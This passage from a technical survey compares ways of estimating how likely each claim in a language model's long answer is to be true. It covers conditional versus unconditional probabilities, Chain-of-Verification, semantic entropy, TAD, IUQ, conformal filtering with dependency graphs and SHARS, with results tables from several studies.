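Leaving the claims as they are can also cause problems. In one of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, the answer says that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If the claim omits "footballer", a source about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it. On biographies of people who share a name, the checker was right about 68.7% of unaltered claims and 73.4% to 76.2% of rewritten ones.

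Gunjal and Durrett's method adds as little as possible to a claim, usually a profession, a birth year or a place. A profession is a poor choice when the model may have got it wrong. It would be safer to identify the person the claim is about with details from the user's question, which do not depend on the model's answer.

Even careful rewriting cannot make every claim independent of earlier ones. Claim 4, "The prize was for work on polymers", presupposes a prize. Written out in full, it becomes "She won a chemistry prize in 1931 for work on polymers", which contains claim 3. The full sentence is false if she won no such prize, so its unconditional probability equals the joint probability of claims 3 and 4.

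### Which probability suits which use

A system that flags doubtful claims should use each claim's unconditional probability, because a reader who sees a highlighted sentence wants to know whether it is true. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that P(True) can estimate this probability, though it roughly doubles the generation time. However, the prompt would have to leave out the preceding text, or the model would have to treat that text as possibly false.

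The conditional probability is useful alongside the unconditional one. If the prize claim has an unconditional probability of 0.41 and a conditional one of 0.8, most of the doubt is about the scientist's field, so the reader should check that first. The probability of the prize claim becomes 0.8 if a source shows that she was a chemist and 0.02 if it shows that she was a physicist.

**Deleting claims** also calls for unconditional probabilities, but the program must account for how the claims depend on one another. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to attach a confidence to each claim, which a program can use to leave out doubtful ones. Suppose the program deletes every claim scored below 0.6. With conditional scores, it would delete "She was a chemist" (0.5) and keep "She won a chemistry prize in 1931" (0.8). The reader would still conclude that she was a chemist, but would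 no longer see the claim that most needed checking. Unconditional scores would remove both claims. Joint scores would also remove the year of death, although it is probably right.

If a later claim implies an earlier one, the later claim's unconditional probability cannot be higher than the earlier one's. For example, "She was the first chemist to win the prize" cannot be more probable than "She was a chemist". Consistent scores would therefore never lead a program to delete the earlier claim and keep the later one. Models' scores may not be consistent, so a program should recheck any claim that depended on a deleted one.

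*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) prompts a model to score each claim in a mathematical solution independently and to use the links between claims only as context. The scores are meant to be unconditional, but the model reads all the claims together and may still assume the earlier ones are true when scoring later ones.

**Trusting the whole answer** requires the joint probability of its claims if a single error would make it useless. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, using the conditional value for the second claim. Multiplying the stand-alone scores instead gives 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.205, about half the correct value, because it counts the doubt about her field twice.

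Safety engineers face the same choice when they argue that a system is safe. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lets them keep a claim conditional on its context, or average over the context when they need an overall figure, and includes safeguards against this kind of double discounting.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the problem with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and so does the pair, although the product is only a quarter. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the pair never succeeds, but the product is still a quarter. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the joint probability is

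P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the biography, ρ is about 0.79.

Lin and colleagues also measured the gap in simulated household tasks, where Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts of up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it took the model no further from its goal. Multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual chance that all 20 were correct was 0.622. For 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Errors were concentrated in some attempts, partly because some tasks were harder than others.

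Multiplying confidence scores also magnifies any overconfidence in them. In another of their experiments, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four scores in a chain.

Without the conditional values, separate probabilities set only loose limits on the joint one. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives these limits for m claims with probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

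max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95 for ten claims, and anywhere from 0 to 0.95 for 40.

Many readers can tolerate a few errors and want to know roughly what fraction of an answer's claims are true. The expected factual precision is the average of the claims' unconditional probabilities, however strongly the claims depend on one another, so these readers do not need the joint probability.

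## Tests of confidence estimates with and without the preceding text

Experiments have given mixed results on whether a model judges a claim better with the surrounding answer in its context. In one study, P(True) separated true claims from false ones at least as well when the prompt included context. In another, a model improved its answers more when it answered check questions without seeing its draft. The experiments removed different things from the context, and most did not isolate the effect of the preceding text.

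### P(True) for a claim alone and with context

The most direct comparison is in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*. The researchers had seven open models write long answers to three sets of questions. One set asks for biographies of 500 people, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu covers 7,917 subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

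The models then judged their own claims. In one version, the prompt contained only the claim and an instruction to answer "True" or "False" from the model's own knowledge. The other version added context on a line labelled "Topic" and an instruction not to use the topic to evaluate the statement. The score in both versions was P(True). The study gives this comparison for three models, all from 2024 or earlier and with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

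| Model | Questions | AUROC, claim alone | AUROC, with context | ECE, claim alone | ECE, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Biographies | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.326 | 0.355 |
| Llama 3 8B | LongFact | 0.698 | 0.744 | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildHallu | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Mistral 7B | Biographies | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.302 | 0.248 |
| Mistral 7B | LongFact | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.157 |
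| Mistral 7B | WildHallu | 0.751 | 0.798 | 0.240 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2 7B | Biographies | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.293 | 0.265 |
| Qwen2 7B | LongFact | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2 7B | WildHallu | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.187 | 0.172 |

Context raised AUROC in seven of the nine comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. It reduced calibration error in every case except Llama's biographies. The average gain in AUROC was 0.055 on LongFact and 0.033 on WildHallu, but less than 0.01 on biographies. This is probably because a claim from a biography usually names the person, so the context adds little, whereas a claim about a broader topic may be hard to interpret without the question.

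The choice of method mattered more than the context did. Sampling agreement had a higher AUROC than P(True) with context in eight of the nine cases and a lower calibration error in all nine.

The comparison is limited mainly by its definition of "context", which can be either the passage that the claim came from or the prompt that produced the answer. The study's results do not separate the two. A passage can include the claim itself and the text before and after it, while the prompt contains none of the answer. If the gain came from the prompt, it shows that a model judges a claim better when it knows the question, but not how the preceding text affects that judgment.

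The researchers also averaged the claim scores within each answer and compared the averages with the answers' factual precision. For Qwen2's biographies, context raised the rank correlation between these averages and factual precision from 0.53 to 0.67, although the AUROC for single claims did not change. This could happen if context helped the model tell accurate biographies from inaccurate ones but did not help it find the false claims within a biography.

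### Answering check questions without the draft

The case for hiding the answer rests largely on Chain-of-Verification, in which a model answers questions to check its own draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried three ways of answering the questions:

- In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that contains the draft.
- In the two-step version, it writes the questions with the draft in context, then answers all of them in a new prompt that contains only the questions.
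- In the factored version, it answers each question in its own prompt, so its answers cannot affect one another either.

The tests used Llama 65B, a model from 2023. They measured precision for the lists, FActScore for the biographies, and F1, which combines precision and recall, for short questions with several answers.

| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
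| Harder lists | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Short questions with several answers | 39% | 46% | not tested | 48% |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. Also hiding the check answers from one another made no consistent difference. The two-step version did better on the easier lists, and the factored version was barely ahead on the harder ones. Each set of lists had only about 55 questions.

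In biographies, hiding the draft improved the FActScore less than the other parts of the method did. Checking with the draft in context raised the score by 4.9 points, and hiding the draft added another 2.9. Having the model then compare each check answer with the draft for contradictions added 7.7 more, for a score of 71.4%. The best version therefore hid the draft while the model answered the check questions and restored it for the comparison.

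The method also raised precision by leaving claims out. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts in the draft to 11.7 in the factored version and 12.3 with the comparison step. Multiplying these counts by the FActScores gives roughly 9.3 supported facts in the draft, 7.5 in the factored version and 8.8 with the comparison step.

A recent test on newer models found little or no benefit. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran Chain-of-Verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with each check question answered independently. The models had to give the formulas of molecules, the space groups of crystals (a classification of their symmetry) and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The share of wrong answers among those given changed as follows:

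| Type of answer | Without checking | With Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The formation-energy figures include a correction, because the grading program had misread one kind of minus sign.

The models may not have learned the formulas. Without checking, they got no formulas wrong for the best-known compounds and 58% wrong for the most recently recorded ones. A new session removes misleading text, but it cannot supply a formula the model never learned. When a program checked the formulas against a database and gave the model the correct one after a mistake, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Polat and colleagues did not test a version with the draft in context, so their results show the limits of the whole method but don't isolate the effect of hiding the draft.

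A check may detect an error even if it cannot correct it. Polat and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each question and flagged formulas on which the samples disagreed. This method caught 86% of the wrong formulas for the rarer compounds, but across all compounds, only 40% of the flagged formulas were wrong.

Detecting a likely error is enough if the model can decline to answer. *Do I Really Know?*, which trains models on check questions answered without the first response in context, also teaches them to abstain when their answers are inconsistent. On trivia questions, the training cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% of the total and its right answers from 77.0% to 74.3%. Abstaining whenever sampled answers disagreed did nearly as well for this model, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right. For the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, this rule caused far too many abstentions and left only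 14.8% right answers, compared with 50.0% after the training.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in a new session with reviews in the session that had produced the text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, and the same model then looked for them. Its F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It found 48% of the factual errors in the new session and 50% in the original.

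A second review in the original session, with the first review still in context, did clearly worse than a review in a new session (21.7%). The finished text was in context in every review, so the experiment tested the effect of the conversation that produced the text, not the effect of the text before a claim. The records are also weak, and Song excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review because he could not confirm that its records were unedited model output.

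### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but not much else about them online. The researchers extracted 150 claims and labelled them true or false by hand. A language model turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question.

They then grouped the new answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "1931" and "in the year 1931" count as one answer. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

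H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

For example, the question might be "When did she win the prize?" The original claim and two new answers give 1931, while the third new answer gives 1934. The shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. It would be zero if all four agreed and 2 bits if all four differed. A claim's final score is the average entropy over its questions, and a high score means the claim is doubtful.

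On these biographies, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and using a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs.

The calculation always includes part of the original answer, because the claim counts as one of the four answers and the questions can carry over its assumptions. The formula works whether or not the prompt for the new answers includes the biography so far, but this choice changes what the score means. If "She was a chemist" is in the prompt, all the new answers may name the same chemistry prize because of that sentence, and low entropy would show only that the claim fits the biography. Without the biography in the prompt, agreement would be better evidence that the model associates the prize with her.

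### How other text in the context affects a judge

Some recent experiments keep the answer fixed and change the accompanying text. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge short answers by Qwen3-8B, with and without the reasoning that led to them. The judges could not reason before giving a verdict. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right.

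| Judge | Answers accepted, without reasoning | Answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct verdicts, without reasoning | Correct verdicts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

The same reasoning misled the weakest of these judges but helped two of the stronger ones find mistakes. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrongly placed the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the album *American Idiot* and reasoned consistently from that error to a wrong answer, which weak judges accepted.

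Seeing the reasoning did not always help strong judges. On questions that required combining several facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts fell from 84.6% to 78.4% when it saw the reasoning, because it rejected more right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, all the judges accepted more answers after seeing it.

Whether the judge had written the reasoning itself seemed to matter little. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them right after writing them, and 61.7% when, as an outside judge, it saw the same kind of answer and reasoning. Other evidence suggests that authorship matters for correcting errors. Song cites work by Tsui in which models without a reasoning mode often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from an outside source.

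Tu and colleagues tested how the content of the reasoning affects a verdict by inserting four statements unrelated to the question, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit around the Sun. The statements were all true, all false, or true except for one, and came before or after the original reasoning. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted.

| Inserted statements | Qwen3-8B, before the reasoning | Qwen3-8B, after the reasoning | GPT-4o, before the reasoning | GPT-4o, after the reasoning |
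|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four true | 61.0% | 86.0% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| Three true, one false | 58.8% | 82.2% | 13.4% | 35.8% |
| Four false | 47.6% | 76.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |

When nothing was inserted, Qwen3-8B accepted 91.0% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 48.6%. Statements inserted at the start reduced acceptance more than the same statements inserted at the end. Tu and colleagues suggest that an error at the beginning casts doubt on everything after it, as it might for a human reader.

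However, the effect is only partly due to the statements being false. Putting true but irrelevant statements first lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance by 30 points, and making them false lowered it by another 13. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers after four false statements than after four true ones. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the interruption. Lower acceptance also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since a judge may be rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones.

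An earlier mistake in a biography would probably have a different effect from a false statement about the Earth's orbit in an answer about music. The orbit statement looks out of place and can make the whole text look careless. If a biography wrongly says "She was a chemist", a later claim that she won a chemistry prize would look more plausible because it fits with that mistake.

Irrelevant text can also raise confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, took unfinished solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-32B and asked the model how confident it was in them. They kept the solutions the same but added passages from Shakespeare's plays before the problem in some prompts. The model gave its highest confidence score to 62.0% of the solutions with no added text, 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 90.4% with about 16,000 tokens. The added text contained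 no evidence about the solutions, so it gave the model no good reason to be more confident.

The model also checked its work less. Rodionov and colleagues had it rewrite the last 64 tokens of nearly finished solutions. It ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. It also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often with the added text. A biography of a few hundred words is much closer in length to the 128-token condition, where the effect on confidence was small.

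*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found a similar effect on factual claims. Five models all accepted more false claims about wind energy after reading text on unrelated subjects. The average increase ranged from about 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the claim. In most of Tu and colleagues' tests, irrelevant text lowered acceptance instead, so the direction of the effect depends on the task and on where the text appears.

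Measurements inside models show some of the same sensitivity to preceding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity how likely a sentence is to be true. In four models, the estimates shifted noticeably even with context that should not have affected them.

The researchers also shifted the models' internal representation of an earlier statement along the scale from false to true. Related later statements moved along the same scale, though the earlier one only partly determined their positions. If this carries over to long answers, a model that has written "chemist" but internally represents it as doubtful could also be less confident about the chemistry prize. In-context confidence would then lie between the prize's conditional and unconditional probabilities.

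### Why context can help in one test and hurt in another

When researchers remove the context, a model using Chain-of-Verification answers a question such as "When did she win the prize?" without seeing the year it wrote in the draft, so it cannot copy that year. With P(True), the year is still in the claim, so the model can simply agree with it.

Removing the context also harms P(True) more than it harms check questions. A check question written from the draft can name the person and the event, but a claim on its own may not identify its subject, as with the two people called Anna Berg. Including the context supplies that information, but it also brings in any mistakes in the answer, so whether it helps overall depends on how many of the false claims follow from earlier mistakes.

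An extreme invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose that without context, the model cannot tell true claims from ordinary false ones, but it scores every snowballed error below every true claim. With context, it scores every true claim above every ordinary false one, but the snowballed errors get the highest scores of all. If a share *s* of the false claims are snowballed, then

AUROC for claims alone = 0.5 × (1 − s) + s

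AUROC with context = 1 − s

If a tenth of the false claims are snowballed, AUROC is 0.55 without the preceding text and 0.90 with it. If half are snowballed, AUROC is 0.75 without the preceding text and 0.50 with it. The two methods have the same AUROC when a third of the false claims are snowballed.

Confidence estimates made with the preceding text can therefore have a higher AUROC and still completely fail to detect snowballed errors, if those errors are rare, as they may be in biographies. On Zhang and colleagues' yes/no questions, most of the false supporting claims were snowballed, so a check without the original answer would have a clear advantage.

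Including only the user's question is a possible compromise. Researchers could test this by having a model judge the same claims with no context, with only the question, with the question and the preceding text, and with the question and a corrected version of that text. The gain from adding only the question would measure how much it helps to identify the subject. The difference between results with the original and corrected text would measure how much earlier mistakes hurt, provided the researchers reported it separately for claims that depend on those mistakes and claims that do not.

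## Lowering confidence in claims that depend on doubtful earlier ones

Instead of leaving out preceding text that may contain mistakes, a program can keep it, estimate how doubtful each part is, and lower its confidence in any claim that depends on a doubtful part. In the invented biography, doubt about "chemist" should lower confidence in the chemistry prize and the work on polymers, but not in the two dates. The hard part is working out which claims depend on which.

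### Correcting each token for doubt about the one before

TAD (trainable attention-based dependency), the method in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, uses the law of total probability, the same rule that gave the prize its unconditional probability of 0.41. Vazhentsev and colleagues apply it to tokens instead of claims. If T means that a token is correct and F that it is wrong, then

P(tᵢ = T) = P(tᵢ = T | tᵢ₋₁ = T) × P(tᵢ₋₁ = T) + P(tᵢ = T | tᵢ₋₁ = F) × P(tᵢ₋₁ = F)

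TAD sets the first factor to the probability the model gave the token while writing, on the premise that the model treats earlier tokens as correct. It gets the chance that the previous token is correct from the same calculation one step earlier. The remaining term, P(tᵢ = T | tᵢ₋₁ = F), is the chance that a token is correct even though the one before it is wrong. In the biography, this corresponds to the 0.02 chance that someone who was not a chemist won a chemistry prize. The model doesn't compute this term while writing, because it conditions only on the text it wrote.

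TAD estimates the missing term with a regression, G. G takes as input the two known probabilities and the attention weights between the current token and the previous one, which measure how much each part of the network draws on the previous token. For G, a linear regression worked about as well as a small neural network.

To train G, the researchers had models answer questions that came with reference answers. They labeled a token 1 if it also appeared in the reference and 0 if it did not, and used these labels as the unconditional probabilities. Rearranging the formula then gives a training target:

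G = [P(tᵢ) − P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₁) × P(tᵢ₋₁)] / [1 − P(tᵢ₋₁)]

After a token labeled 0, the target is simply the current token's label. After a token labeled 1, the formula divides by zero.

A second labeling scheme also uses AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the meaning of the whole answer matches the reference. If the AlignScore is 0.6, tokens found in the reference get 0.8 and all others get 0.6. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.9. If that token is in the reference and the previous one is not, the target is (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.6)/0.4 = 0.65. If the previous token is in the reference and the current one is not, the target is (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.8)/0.2 = −0.6, which cannot be a probability. G is therefore better seen as a learned correction than as an estimate of the missing probability. The labels are also only a rough guide to truth, since a word like "the" nearly always counts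 as correct.

In the "Spanish" example, the question was which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the US. Only the first token of Gemma 7B's wrong answer looked doubtful. Suppose the probabilities were 0.3 for "Spanish" and 0.95 for each of four more tokens. The average is 0.82, which looks safe. If G is 0.1 throughout, the corrected value for the second token is

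0.95 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.355

The next three are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48, and the average over all five tokens falls to 0.39.

The corrected values rise because some of the doubt disappears at every step. With these numbers, they would approach 0.67 however doubtful the first token was. This follows from TAD's assumption that only the previous token matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues base the assumption on a test in which Gemma 7B's attention was strongest on the previous token 76% of the time. They list the assumption as a limitation.

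The assumption is a bigger problem in a biography, where "She was born in 1901" comes between "chemist" and the prize. TAD can pass doubt about "chemist" to the prize only through the date. If G correctly treats the date as independent, confidence in the date recovers and little doubt is left to pass on. Otherwise, the date gets a score that is too low.

The researchers tested TAD on whole answers, so their results do not show how well it finds false claims within an answer. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the lowest scores always go to the worst answers and 0 if the scores are no better than random. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with answer quality measured by word overlap with a reference for the first five datasets and by accuracy for the other four.

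| Task | Dataset | Best other method | TAD | TAD with AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | XSum | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | SamSum | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Long answers | PubMedQA | 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Long answers | MedQUAD | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Long answers | TruthfulQA | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Short answers | CoQA | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
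| Short answers | SciQ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short answers | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

At least one version of TAD beat every other method on seven of the nine datasets. However, TAD was trained on labeled examples from each dataset, while the other methods used no training. When the researchers trained it on the other eight datasets instead, its score for Gemma 7B on PubMedQA fell from 0.58 to 0.29. Perplexity, which is based on the average log probability of the answer's tokens, scored 0.53. Part of TAD's advantage therefore comes from training on the same type of question.

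TAD is very cheap, adding about 0.1% to the running time. The methods that draw several samples added 340% to 460%.

### Separate questions and doubt that fades with distance

Checking whether sampled answers agree fails to catch an error when every new answer starts with the same mistake. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and made up a life story to match. Its other sampled biographies were very similar, but it gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession in a new session.

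Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), adds such questions to sampling agreement. The model writes five long answers and splits them into claims. For each claim it writes up to three questions and answers them in a new session, three times each in the GPT-4o runs. It then estimates what percentage of the new answers contradict the claim or any claim before it. The claim's faithfulness score is

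F(cᵢ) = 1 − the average share of contradictions over the claim's questions

If two questions about the prize had contradiction rates of 2/3 and 1/3, the faithfulness of claim 3 would be 0.5. Average faithfulness on biographies ranged from 0.68 for Mistral Small to 0.93 for GPT-4o. On LongFact, which covers better-known topics, it was above 0.9 for all five models reported.

IUQ then passes doubt forward. The doubt about a claim is 1 − F, and each claim receives its own doubt plus a share of the doubt about every earlier claim:

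W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over j = 1, …, i

The exponential makes the share shrink with distance, and λ sets how fast.

The paper's last step defines a claim's uncertainty as U = S × W, where S is the sampling agreement. This is a problem because S rises with support for the claim, while W rises with doubt about it. A claim that none of the five answers supports would have an uncertainty of zero, the lowest possible. The product doesn't work as a confidence score either, because it rises with doubt.

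Replacing S with 1 − S would fix the direction but would give zero uncertainty to any claim that all the samples support, including the false profession in the paper's example. A formula such as S/(1 + W), read as confidence, would behave as the paper describes. The printed formula doesn't show which version produced the results.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the scores.

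| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens in the original answer | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| Entropy of answers to the separate questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The first two rows compare token-based scores with and without the original answer in context. The perplexity average leaves out GPT-4o, which had the lowest entropy result on biographies. Without GPT-4o, the entropy average rises to 0.722, about 0.10 above the perplexity average. However, perplexity did better for Llama 3.3 (0.661 against 0.633). Short answers also leave less room for differences in wording, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from removing the preceding text.

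In an ablation on four of the models, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time and found that passing doubt from earlier claims to later ones contributes little.

| How IUQ passes doubt forward | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| Exponential decay | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| Linear weights | 0.835 | 0.731 |
| Running total of all earlier doubt | 0.812 | 0.727 |

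Exponential decay raised the average score by 0.007 on biographies and 0.005 on LongFact. Most of the gain on biographies came from Gemma 3, whose score rose from 0.847 to 0.867. For the same four models, sampling agreement alone averaged 0.825 on biographies, so the separate questions added 0.024, more than three times the gain from decay. The other two ways of passing doubt forward lowered the scores.

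If errors spread only weakly in biographies, we would expect small gains. IUQ may also count some uncertainty twice. If a model is uncertain whether the scientist was a chemist, its answers to "What prizes did she win?" in a new session should already be inconsistent. That inconsistency lowers the prize claim's score, so lowering it again for uncertainty about her field makes it too low. TAD avoids this problem because it starts from probabilities conditional on the earlier text being correct.

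However, the ablation may understate the effect of earlier doubt. The contradiction check also compares the new answers with all the earlier claims, so some doubt can reach later claims even in the version that is meant to pass none on.

### Keeping a claim only if its supports remain

The distance between two claims is a poor guide to whether one depends on the other. Suppose the separate questions cast doubt only on "She was a chemist", with 1 − F = 0.5, and that λ is also 0.5. IUQ then passes a doubt of 0.30 to claim 2, her year of birth, but only 0.18 to the claim about the prize and 0.11 to the claim about polymers. Her year of birth depends least on whether she was a chemist, but it gets the largest penalty because it comes next.

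A dependency graph avoids this by recording which claims depend on which others. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to filter solutions to mathematics problems. It builds on *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), which deletes every claim whose confidence is below a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the threshold from a sample of human-checked answers so that the remaining claims are all correct in, say, 90% of answers.

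Filtering claims one at a time can leave gaps in the reasoning. In one solution, two steps gave different expressions for the slope of a line, and a third step set them equal. The earlier method deleted one of the expressions but kept the step that used it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require an answer to be coherently factual, meaning that a reader can deduce each claim from the question, established facts and the claims before it.

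They have GPT-4o draw an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest on it. A program removes all claims above a given level of risk, then goes through the rest in order and removes any claim with a missing ancestor. (A claim's ancestors are the claims it rests on, the claims those rest on, and so on.)

In the invented biography, claim 3 depends on claim 1, and claim 4 depends on claim 3. The table compares the result of lowering confidence through these dependencies with the result of distance decay, using in-context confidence and a cutoff of 0.6.

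| Claim | True? | In-context confidence | Doubt passed on from claim 1 by distance | Result with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemist | no | 0.5 | | removed, below the cutoff |
| 2. Born in 1901 | yes | 0.9 | 0.30 | kept |
| 3. Chemistry prize in 1931 | no | 0.8 | 0.18 | removed, rests on claim 1 |
| 4. Work on polymers | no | 0.8 | 0.11 | removed, rests on claim 3 |
| 5. Died in 1970 | yes | 0.9 | 0.07 | kept |

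To set the cutoff, the program filters each human-checked answer at every possible level of risk and finds the level at which the first incoherent version appears. It then picks a cutoff strict enough for the chosen error rate α. With n checked answers, the chance that a new filtered answer is coherently factual is at least 1 − α and, if the graphs are good, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 50 answers, α = 0.1 and good graphs, the chance is between 90% and 92%. The lower limit holds even if the graphs are bad, provided that new questions resemble the checked ones.

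On competition mathematics, this method reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The researchers also tried a simple chain, in which each claim depends on all the earlier ones, but at most settings it kept fewer claims than the graph. In the biography, a chain would delete all five claims, including both correct dates. The chain did better on another set of reasoning problems, probably because most steps there depend on the ones before.

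Graph filtering also gave the model a better starting point for a second attempt than the earlier method did. GPT's initial error rate on the problems was 28%. When both methods were set to allow 5% errors and GPT filled in the gaps in the filtered solutions, its error rate fell to 10% with graph filtering and 26% with the earlier method. When both were set to allow 15% errors, the rates were 14% and 19%, respectively.

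The graphs did not work for biographies, however. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw them for FActScore answers, they got nonsensical results with cycles, in which claims depend on each other. This is perhaps because biographical claims, unlike the steps of a proof, can support each other in both directions: being a chemist makes a chemistry prize more likely, and a chemistry prize makes it more likely that someone was a chemist. Allowing arrows only from earlier claims to later ones would remove the cycles. It would also suit snowballing, in which an earlier claim leads to a later one.

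One of their scoring rules could make snowballing harder to detect. It averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it. If most sampled biographies call the scientist a chemist and give her the same prize, the agreement on the prize would raise confidence in "chemist".

Removing every dependent claim also goes too far, because a claim can be true even if its support is false. If the biography had said "She ran a chemistry laboratory in Leipzig" and the graph linked this claim to "chemist", rejecting "chemist" would remove the claim, though a physicist could have run the laboratory. Combining a graph with the law of total probability would lower confidence in dependent claims instead of removing them. The graph would identify which claims to correct, and the formula would determine by how much, giving 0.41 for the prize and leaving the dates at 0.9.

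For whole claims, estimating the missing term may not require a regression. A program could ask the model directly how likely the prize would be if she had not been a chemist. That takes an extra question for each dependency between claims, but a biography would have few of them.

### Rejecting doubtful sentences during writing

All of these methods score or filter text that already exists. SHARS, introduced by Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, works while the model is writing. It checks each new sentence and lets the model continue only from text that passes. In the biography, it would aim to catch "She was a chemist" before the model could add that she won a chemistry prize.

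The check is a version of semantic entropy in which the model pairs each claim with the person or thing it is about before writing questions. If the sampled answers vary too much, the claim fails. The model rewrites the sentence to remove any failed claims, or discards it if every claim fails. After several failures in a row, the model stops.

A published summary of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* gives results for Qwen3-32B on FActScore biographies. It compares two settings of SHARS, one favoring more information and the other precision, with alternative methods. The strongest alternative, Self-Endorse, checks for agreement among several sampled answers.

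| Method | Requests answered | Unsupported claims per answer | Supported claims per answer | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 99.5% | 8.8 | 9.7 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 4.9 | 8.4 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 4.2 | 11.7 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 3.1 | 11.1 | 78.4% |

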